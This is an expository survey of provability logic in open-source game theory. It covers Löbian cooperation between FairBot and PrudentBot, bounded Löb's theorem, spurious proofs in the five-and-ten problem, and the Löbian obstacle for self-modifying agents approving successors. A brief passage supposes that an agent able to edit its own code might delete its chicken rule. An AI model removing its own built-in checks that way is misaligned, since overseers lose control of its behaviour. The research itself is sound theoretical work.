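FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. Write X(Y) for the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. Then, for every X,

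PA ⊢ FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The diagonal lemma provides a formula FB that refers to its own code in this way. No computer can run this FairBot, because a search through all PA proofs never ends if it finds nothing. For now, "X cooperates with Y" means that the sentence X(Y) is true of the ordinary natural numbers. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

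When FairBot plays itself, both programs cooperate. It looks just as consistent for both searches to fail and both programs to defect, but Löb's theorem rules this out. Let φ be the sentence FB(FB). By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so FairBot cooperates with itself. Vladimir Slepnev found this proof.

The two programs need not be copies. Suppose two people write FairBots independently. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. It also proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

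Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories, provided that both theories include a common one in which the argument works. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot searches in PA*, the theory from the previous section that asserts PA's inconsistency. The other searches in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". The programs still cooperate, even though the two theories contradict each other.

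FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition. FairBot meets both, but showing why requires a better method than writing a new Löbian argument for every pair of programs.

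### Provability logic

The method comes from GL (for Gödel and Löb), the modal logic of provability. Its formulas consist of variables, ⊥, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The rules of GL are modus ponens and "from A, infer □A", which is D1. Its axioms include D2 and the internal version of Löb's theorem. D3 follows from these axioms and rules, so GL does not need it as an axiom.

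To translate a formula of GL into arithmetic, we replace each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA. If GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if GL does not prove a formula, PA fails to prove at least one of its translations. GL therefore proves every general law of provability that PA can prove. Cooperation proofs use only the first, easier direction.

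Self-reference enters through the fixed-point theorem. A formula φ(p) is modalised in p if every p in it lies inside some □. For each such formula, there is a formula ψ without p such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Here are three examples:

| Condition on p | Solution | In words |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence is equivalent to "PA is consistent" |
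| p ↔ □p | ⊤ (a tautology) | Henkin's sentence is provable |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent" |

The restriction to modalised formulas matters, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution.

Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose action is given by a modalised formula about how its opponent acts against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently even when they behave the same way. A match between modal agents gives a set of conditions like those in the table. By the fixed-point theorem, these conditions have exactly one solution, which does not depend on the details of the programs' code.

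### Evaluating a match world by world

To find the solution, imagine an endless chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every □A is true there, even □⊥. (The model M of PA* in the previous section was like this.) From world 1 upwards, □⊥ is false. If PA is sound, the chain answers three questions about a formula A without variables:

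- PA proves A exactly when A is true at every world.
- PA+1 proves A exactly when A is true at every world from 1 upwards.
- A is true of the ordinary natural numbers exactly when it is true at every world from some point on.

Write d for "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", p for "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and f for "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". The definitions of the programs give

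- d ↔ □⊥
- p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d)
- f ↔ □p.

The second □ in the condition on p expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it. The table shows the first-named program's action, then the second's. The last column gives the actions when PrudentBot's second condition uses PA instead of PA+1, so that p ↔ □f ∧ □¬d.

| World | FairBot, FairBot | FairBot, DefectBot | PrudentBot, FairBot | PrudentBot with PA only, FairBot |
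|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| 3 and above | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |

At world 0 every formula beginning with □ is true, so every program except DefectBot cooperates. At world 1 each FairBot in the first column cooperates because the other cooperated at world 0, and both keep cooperating at every later world for the same reason. In the second column, FairBot defects from world 1 onward because □⊥ is false there.

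In the third column, □f holds at world 1 because f is true at world 0. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬d is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and it is true at later worlds because d is false there. So PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate at every world. In the last column, the second condition is □¬d. Since d is true at world 0, □¬d fails at world 1, and PrudentBot defects there. FairBot starts defecting one world later, at world 2.

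PrudentBot needs PA+1 to verify that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because its search for a proof fails. By Gödel's second theorem, PA never proves that such a search fails, but PA+1 proves it in this case. PrudentBot's own defection against DefectBot is also provable in PA+1 but not in PA, so PrudentBot cooperates with itself too. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's second condition reduces to □□⊥, which is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false afterwards, so PrudentBot defects.

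Barasz and colleagues show that no simpler modal agent achieves this without consulting DefectBot. Suppose that X's action depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula therefore has the same value for FairBot as for CooperateBot, and X cooperates with both.

No modal agent does as well as possible against every opponent. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

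We can compute the outcome of a match between modal agents without searching for proofs. According to Soares, the computation takes quadratic time, and the chain of worlds shows why. Once a formula □A becomes false at some world, it stays false at all higher worlds, so if the match involves n such formulas, their values can change at most n times on the way up. Once these values stay the same from one world to the next, they never change again, because they determine everything else. So we need to check at most about n worlds, and each takes one pass through the formulas.

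### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem is not the only route to cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes an alternative that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has proposed. It rests on a lemma of James Payor:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
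4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma, both of which the proof of Löb's theorem needs. But it starts from a stronger assumption, since line 4 derives Löb's assumption from Payor's. The two results differ in a model with a single world that sees itself. There □x has the same truth value as x, so □x → x is true even if x is false, and Löb's theorem fails. Payor's lemma still holds, because □(□x → x) is true there and the assumption □(□x → x) → x then gives x.

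To use the lemma, let x be the sentence that both players cooperate, and let each player cooperate exactly when PA proves □x → x. Then □(□x → x) → x follows from the definitions, and by the lemma both cooperate. With PA's ordinary provability predicate, this construction changes the proof more than the players' behaviour, because □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent by Löb's theorem. The lemma is more useful for notions of proof or belief that violate D3, or for which D3 is resource-intensive.

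### Searches that end

A program that can run in practice has to limit its search for proofs. Let FairBotₖ search only proofs of at most k symbols, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has such a proof. Barasz and colleagues took it as known that their results carry over to bounded searches. But in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls never having seen a satisfactory proof of this, and suspecting that nobody had written one up because the claim might be false.

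Critch (2016) then supplied a proof, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In a slightly simplified form, the bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a theory S and a formula φ(k). Suppose that, for some number k₁, S proves

∀k > k₁ (□ₖφ(k) → φ(k)).

Then for every k above some threshold k₂, φ(k) has a proof in S of at most k symbols. If φ(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself, the assumption holds by FairBotₖ's definition. So for every large enough k, two copies of FairBotₖ each find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

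It may seem that a proof about a search through all proofs of length k must itself be longer than k. But the proof only describes the search and does not carry it out. Most of it is the same for every k, and a particular k adds little more than the cost of writing k down. Critch's assumptions about S make this precise:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols.
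- S allows abbreviations.
- If φ has a proof of length n, then S can verify that proof with another one whose length is at most proportional to n.

In outline, the argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of proof lengths. The self-referential sentence ψ(k) is now equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then φ(k)". The limit g(k) must be much smaller than k but eventually exceed every multiple of log k, as the square of log k does. S proves ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length, so the proof for a particular k fits within g(k). The longest step is D3, where S has to verify a proof of g(k) symbols. The argument works if this takes fewer than k symbols.

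We prove the theorem about S from outside S, so its threshold is an ordinary natural number. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold might be a nonstandard number, in which case no real program would ever reach it. That objection would apply if the theorem only stated that S proves that some threshold exists.

### A concrete proof system, checked by machine

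Critch's theorem applies to any theory that meets its assumptions. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use a specific theory S, which is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. S has an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, but the axiom does not specify which is which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, with numbers written in binary.

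For this system they drop the assumption about abbreviations and use a theorem in place of the assumption about verifying proofs. If φ has a proof of length n, then S has a proof of this fact whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. This bound is much weaker than the proportional one Critch assumed, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is far smaller than k for large enough k.

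Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean 4. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bounded version of D3, which requires S to work through the checking of a proof symbol by symbol. A. M. Berns had earlier formalised the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but with unbounded provability, which ignores proof length.

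The new system settled an open problem about two programs that are mirror images. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is another name for FairBotₖ. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. Exchanging the action constants C and D throughout a proof in S gives another proof in S of the same length, so exchanging them in both programs also exchanges them in the outcome. This exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

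This proof uses no estimate of proof length, but it depends on the symmetry of S. In a system that treats the two actions differently, a proof and its mirror image might have different lengths, and the argument would not apply.

DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell stated in 2022 that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but bounded Löb's theorem also shows that this is wrong. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The statement DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to p ∨ q, so p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q). A proof of p yields a proof of p ∨ q, which makes p true. By the bounded theorem, p therefore holds for all large k, so DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does.

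### What a failed search costs

The Lean library covers 78 pairings of twelve programs. It settles 69 of them, and the other nine depend on an open question about proof length. If a program searches all proofs of at most k symbols and finds nothing, S can prove this by checking every candidate, but that proof may take far more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a bounded version of Gödel's sentence to show that k symbols are not always enough. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Since S is sound, AntiBot finds nothing and defects. So "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof in S of at most k symbols.

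Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof cannot be shorter than some fixed positive power of n. The nine open pairings depend on whether S has a proof of Con(n) of length about n. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as an open question.

The unbounded version of PrudentBot checks the opponent's defection against DefectBot in the stronger theory PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version that makes both checks in S with the same budget k cooperates with itself or with DupocBot. If S has a proof of at most k symbols that the relevant search fails, the programs cooperate. Otherwise, they defect. A much larger budget for the defection check would leave room to verify the failure exhaustively, so the difficulty comes from the shared budget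 and does not show that prudent cooperation is impossible for real programs.

Another open question is how large k must be for two copies of FairBotₖ to cooperate. The bounded theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine asks, for a fixed proof system, how long the shortest proof of P can be if □P → P has a proof of n symbols. With a polynomial bound with explicit constants, a programmer would know how large a search to allow. The degree-16 bound is far too large to be practical, since even ignoring constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k is about 2¹⁰⁸. The proofs needed may be far shorter, and Levine suggests starting with searches in a weak system to see at which k cooperation first appears.

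Levine also proposes finding an explicit threshold for FairBotₖ in one specific system. The first step is to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, presumably by proving inside S that k eventually exceeds the proof lengths needed in the argument. The second is to apply a "repaired cooperation argument". Levine does not say in the problem statement what fault this argument repairs.

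### Simulation without Löb's theorem

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses randomness to prevent an endless regress of simulations. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

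Such a program needs neither logic nor an astronomically long search, and by Levine's account its proponents consider it more robust than the Löbian approach. But it is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Another limitation, noted by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that each program in the chain observes only the step immediately before it. They ask which of the equilibria that Tennenholtz showed to be possible for programs in general can be achieved by simulation.

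### The logic behind these results

Someone who knows D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma can follow the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Understanding PrudentBot, and modal agents in general, requires GL, its fixed-point theorem and its possible-worlds semantics. Textbooks cover all of this. Barasz and colleagues rely on George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* and a short introduction by Per Lindström, and they take their fixed-point theorems from Lindström.

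The bounded results also require proof complexity, because their hard steps concern how many symbols a proof needs. The open questions about PrudentBot and the threshold for FairBotₖ belong to the same field.

These arguments use model theory mainly through the completeness theorem. To show that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot for all large k, Duclaux and colleagues note that "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot" is true in every model of S. S therefore has a proof of this statement, with a fixed length that nobody needs to calculate, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols to the proof. None of the arguments uses set theory beyond everyday notation.

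## An agent that proves things about its own choice

FairBot decides by proving things about its opponent. An agent that decides by proving things about itself can fail at a trivial choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its universe. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the two programs look roughly like this:

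```
def A():
    look for PA proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
    if one of them has x > y: return 5
    else: return 10

def U():
    return A()
```

The universe pays whatever the agent takes. The agent takes 10 by default and switches to 5 only if it proves that taking 5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

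### The spurious proof

Suppose for now that the search covers every PA proof. Let S be the sentence

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

PA proves each of the following:

1. □S → A() = 5. If S has a proof, the search finds one with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent returns 5.
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of the universe.
3. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). If the agent returns 5, then "A() = 10" is false, and a conditional whose first half is false is true whatever its second half.
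4. □S → S, from lines 1 to 3.
5. S, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes 5. The sentence "if I take 10, I get 0" is then true, but only because the agent does not take 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, which gives the actual payoff for taking 10. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply A() ≠ 10, which is true.

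If the agent searches only proofs of at most k symbols, its code still guarantees □ₖS → S for every k. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which implies that S has a proof of at most k symbols for every large enough k. When k is very small, the search finds nothing and the agent takes 10, so more computing power makes this agent choose worse. How large k must be for the agent to go wrong depends on how long Löbian proofs have to be, which is the open question Levine raises about FairBot.

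### Where the order of the search matters

This agent is contrived, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it can only respond to a proof by taking 5. A less contrived agent would look for any proof that gives a payoff for each action, and act on the first one it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it finds the proof that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, so it takes 10.

But the honest proof may not be the shortest. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, Q, and takes the action the proof recommends if the proof is valid. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it observes anything.) Q looks only for a proof that taking 5 yields 5 and that not taking it yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q finds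 it, the agent takes 5, and the sentence it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, and because it is valid, checking it does not protect the agent.

Slepnev adds that the same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the 10 dollars. The honest proof has to account for that computation and the spurious proof doesn't, so an agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first.

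*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out exactly which search orders are dangerous for one kind of agent. The agent has an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action a, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff, or action 10 if there is a tie. If PA proves that the agent does not take a, then PA proves every such conditional about a, so the agent keeps the first payoff it tries for a.

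Suppose the list for 10 begins with 0 and the list for 5 begins with 5. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, the agent keeps 0 for 10 and 5 for 5, so it takes 5. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A() ≠ 10) → A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes 5. Other lists give other results:

| First payoff tried for 5 | First payoff tried for 10 | Kept for 5 | Kept for 10 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
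| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the second row the agent takes the right action for a bad reason. It proves A() ≠ 5 by a Löbian argument, so it assigns a payoff of 0 to taking 5, which would have paid 5. In general, this agent takes 5 exactly when the first payoff tried for 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff tried for 5.

### Playing chicken with the universe

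One repair is to begin every list with a payoff higher than any the universe could give. An action that the agent provably avoids would then look like the best one, and the agent would take it. Vladimir Nesov had already proposed an explicit rule to the same effect, known as playing chicken with the universe:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
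        find u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

If PA is sound, it never proves A() ≠ a for any action a. If it did, the agent would return the first such action on its list, and PA would have proved a false sentence. So the first loop never returns anything. The second loop finds only one payoff for each action, because proofs of two different payoffs for a would together give a proof of A() ≠ a. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent finds a payoff of 5 for taking the 5 and a payoff of 10 for taking the 10, so it takes the 10.

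Benson-Tilsen also proves that, if payoffs have no upper limit, a list-based agent is sure to take the best action in every transparent universe only if all its lists begin with "infinity". A universe is transparent if PA can prove each action's actual payoff. If any list begins with a number instead, let a be the action whose list begins with the lowest number, and suppose another action has a payoff above that number. By the same Löbian argument as before, PA proves that the agent avoids a, even if a's payoff is a million times larger.

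### What happens in the models

With the chicken rule, PA does not prove that the agent avoids 5, although the agent does avoid it. By the completeness theorem, A() = 5 is true in some model of PA. This model is nonstandard, since A() = 10 in the standard model. The chain of worlds from provability logic shows what kind of model it is, and the table gives the agent's action at each world.

| World | No chicken rule (first program above) | Chicken rule, checking 5 first | Chicken rule, checking 10 first |
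|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 and above | 5 | 10 | 10 |

World 0 corresponds to models in which PA is inconsistent, and world 1 to models in which PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Everything is provable at world 0, including A() ≠ 5, so the agent takes 5 there if the rule checks 5 first. At world 1, A() ≠ 10 is provable because it is true at world 0, so the agent takes 10. From world 2 onward, neither A() ≠ 5 nor A() ≠ 10 is provable, and the agent compares the payoffs.

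So when this agent works out what would happen if it took 5, its conclusions are about structures that contain an infinitely long "proof" that it does not take 5. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent receives the amount it takes in every model of PA. But a payoff can also depend on the arithmetic that differs in these structures. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe where action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

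PA is consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. But the agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes 1, it gets 0", and the agent accepts a payoff of 5 instead. This proof is not vacuous in the earlier sense, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If PA did prove that, it would also prove its own consistency.

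Adding the chicken rule helps only if the rule checks action 2 first. The agent then takes action 1 at world 1, where PA is consistent, so it finds the right payoff. But suppose action 1 pays 10 only if PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This condition is true but fails at world 1, so the agent again gets only 5. Benson-Tilsen's theorem does not apply to these universes because they are not transparent.

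### Is the repair good enough?

A logical counterfactual is a conditional whose "if" clause contradicts a mathematical fact, such as "if this program returned 5" said of a program that returns 10. The main argument for evaluating logical counterfactuals by proof search is that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the universe. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. It finds no proof that either action would exploit the copy, but it then finds a proof that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, so it cooperates. The agent identifies the copy through this proof, however the universe contains it.

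This agent has no explicit chicken rule, but its search has a similar effect. If PA proved that the agent avoids some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would have a reason to take it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) concludes that PA never proves that the agent avoids an action. This is slightly too strong. In the five-and-ten problem, if the agent considers 10 first, PA proves that it takes 10 and hence that it avoids 5. *Two Attempts* allows for this exception, which is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome.

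The protection disappears when the same procedure evaluates a different program. Suppose a program always returns Low, although High would give the best outcome and Med the second best. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the best outcome follows. A procedure that considers Med before High therefore recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to express "what would happen if".

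Benson-Tilsen objects that the chicken rule is designed to sabotage the agent's self-knowledge, and that an agent that can edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only ensure that the action has an infinitesimal probability. Soares calls Benson-Tilsen's result a "somewhat unsatisfactory solution".

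No agent can be certain that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Uncertainty makes conditional probabilities well defined, but they can still be unreasonable. For example, an agent that expects to turn right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits will expect turning right to go badly.

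Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, lets it learn from experience, but that experience can mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an employer who can read the guard's source code would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal. The discussion under Slepnev's post raises another problem for agents that have copies. If all copies share one source of randomness, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, the agent still has to work out how their choices are connected.

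Demski and Garrabrant argue that the difficulty arises because we see decision problems from outside. When we ask which agent would do well in the five-and-ten problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and an environment into which different agents could be placed. An agent inside the universe isn't given that division. People still manage to take the 10 dollars, but nobody has a formal account of how.

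### Other ways to say "if"

*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". On this view, the five-and-ten problem in particular is easy to avoid. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that an agent should not infer an action's payoff from having chosen it. This would block line 3 of the spurious proof. A general theory would still have to specify which inferences remain allowed, especially when the universe contains copies of the agent.

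*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) encodes from the start how the players' policies depend on one another. Classical game theory instead assumes that the other players' policies stay fixed when one player changes policy. The paper defines an "embedded equilibrium" as a set of mutual best responses under the encoded dependencies, so mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium. But the definition relies on an agreed method for evaluating counterfactuals, whereas the proof-based agent was supposed to discover the dependencies for itself.

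A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* explains that standard theories make all counterpossibles vacuously true, much as logical implication does. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid them. An agent unsure which algorithm it runs can read "if my algorithm returned 5" as "if I ran an algorithm that returns 5", which is possible. Only an agent that stays certain of its own algorithm even under this supposition needs counterpossibles. Kocurek grants that an artificial agent with access to its source code may be in that position, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem is.

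Kocurek considers several existing theories for such agents, including one that reinterprets the words in the impossible supposition so that the supposition is true. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable but leaves open which solution is best. It is also unclear how an agent should assign probabilities to counterpossibles.

### Löb's theorem, soundness and a little model theory

The spurious proof needs Löb's theorem and the diagonal lemma. The discussion of models needs the completeness theorem and the idea that a nonstandard number can satisfy the formula for "proof", but not the detailed structure of nonstandard models.

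The chicken rule also depends on the difference between soundness and consistency. Consider an agent that follows the rule but searches for proofs in PA*, the consistent theory that asserts PA's inconsistency. The agent first looks for a proof that A() ≠ 10. PA* proves that every sentence is provable in PA*, including A() ≠ 10, so it proves that the agent takes 10 and therefore does not take 5. But PA* is consistent, so it does not actually prove A() ≠ 10, and the first search finds nothing. The agent then finds the proof that A() ≠ 5 and takes 5.

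## An agent that must trust its successor's proofs

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong when it reasons about its own choice. An agent faces a related difficulty when it reasons about the choices of a program that will replace it. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and it could write an improved version of itself that also acts only on proofs. Writing the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that writing it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in a 2013 MIRI paper on "tiling agents". A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, which approve further ones, as one tile follows another across a floor.

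### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the theory in which the agent looks for proofs, and T′ the theory its successor will use. Several theories are now involved, so write Prov(T′, φ) for the arithmetical sentence that T′ proves φ. For each action b, let Safe(b) be the sentence that b is safe. The agent can read the successor's code, so T proves

- if the successor takes b, then Prov(T′, Safe(b)).

To approve the successor, the agent needs

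- if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is Prov(T′, Safe(b)) → Safe(b), an instance of the reflection principle for T′. The agent can't avoid this step by predicting the successor's action and checking it directly. If it could do this in general, it would have little reason to build a more capable successor. It also can't wait to check the successor's proof line by line, because it has to decide before that proof exists.

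Suppose the successor uses the same theory, so that T′ is T. If T proves Prov(T, Safe(b)) → Safe(b), then by Löb's theorem T proves Safe(b). An agent that could prove this implication for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. If T is sound, it does not prove the implication for any unsafe action, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

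*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that the same thing happens when agents compare actions by expected utility. The agent in the paper has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the check fails. With the reflection principle, the agent could justify a successor of the same design. But if both use the same theory, Löb's theorem implies that this theory proves every action at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would then be the worst possible policy.

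Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on. The machine has a further problem because it cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a machine that carried on could "prove" anything and might happen to find the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

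The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory T that has its own soundness as an axiom, but such a theory is inconsistent, like the theory in an earlier section that had its own consistency as an axiom. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) identifies more exactly which combination of axioms causes trouble. A theory is untrue if it has axioms that express its own truth, axioms that specify a program listing its theorems, and some mild further axioms. Some true theories come very close to this combination.

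### Counting down

A theory can prove the reflection principle for a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

∀x [Prov(Tₙ, φ(x)) → φ(x)],

where Prov applies to φ with the numeral for x filled in. This schema is called uniform reflection. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the current agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Each successor is also a weaker mathematician than its predecessor. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, for instance, and T₆ does not.

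Con(U) stands for the sentence that U is consistent. If T proves Con(U), logicians say that T has greater consistency strength than U. Two agents cannot avoid the countdown by each proving the other consistent. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). T can verify U's proof of Con(T). T also proves that if U is consistent, U proves no false Π1 sentence, because a false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that U could check. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, so T proves Con(T) and is therefore inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that the same reasoning rules out longer circles, in which each theory proves the next one consistent.

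### Ordinals and longer progressions

The countdown could start higher if there were a theory above all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Ordinals can label such theories. They extend the natural numbers as a way of marking positions in a sequence. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. Every ordinal has a next one, and every endless increasing sequence of ordinals has a least ordinal above all its members. But no sequence of ordinals decreases for ever. Any step down from ω, for example, leads to a natural number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

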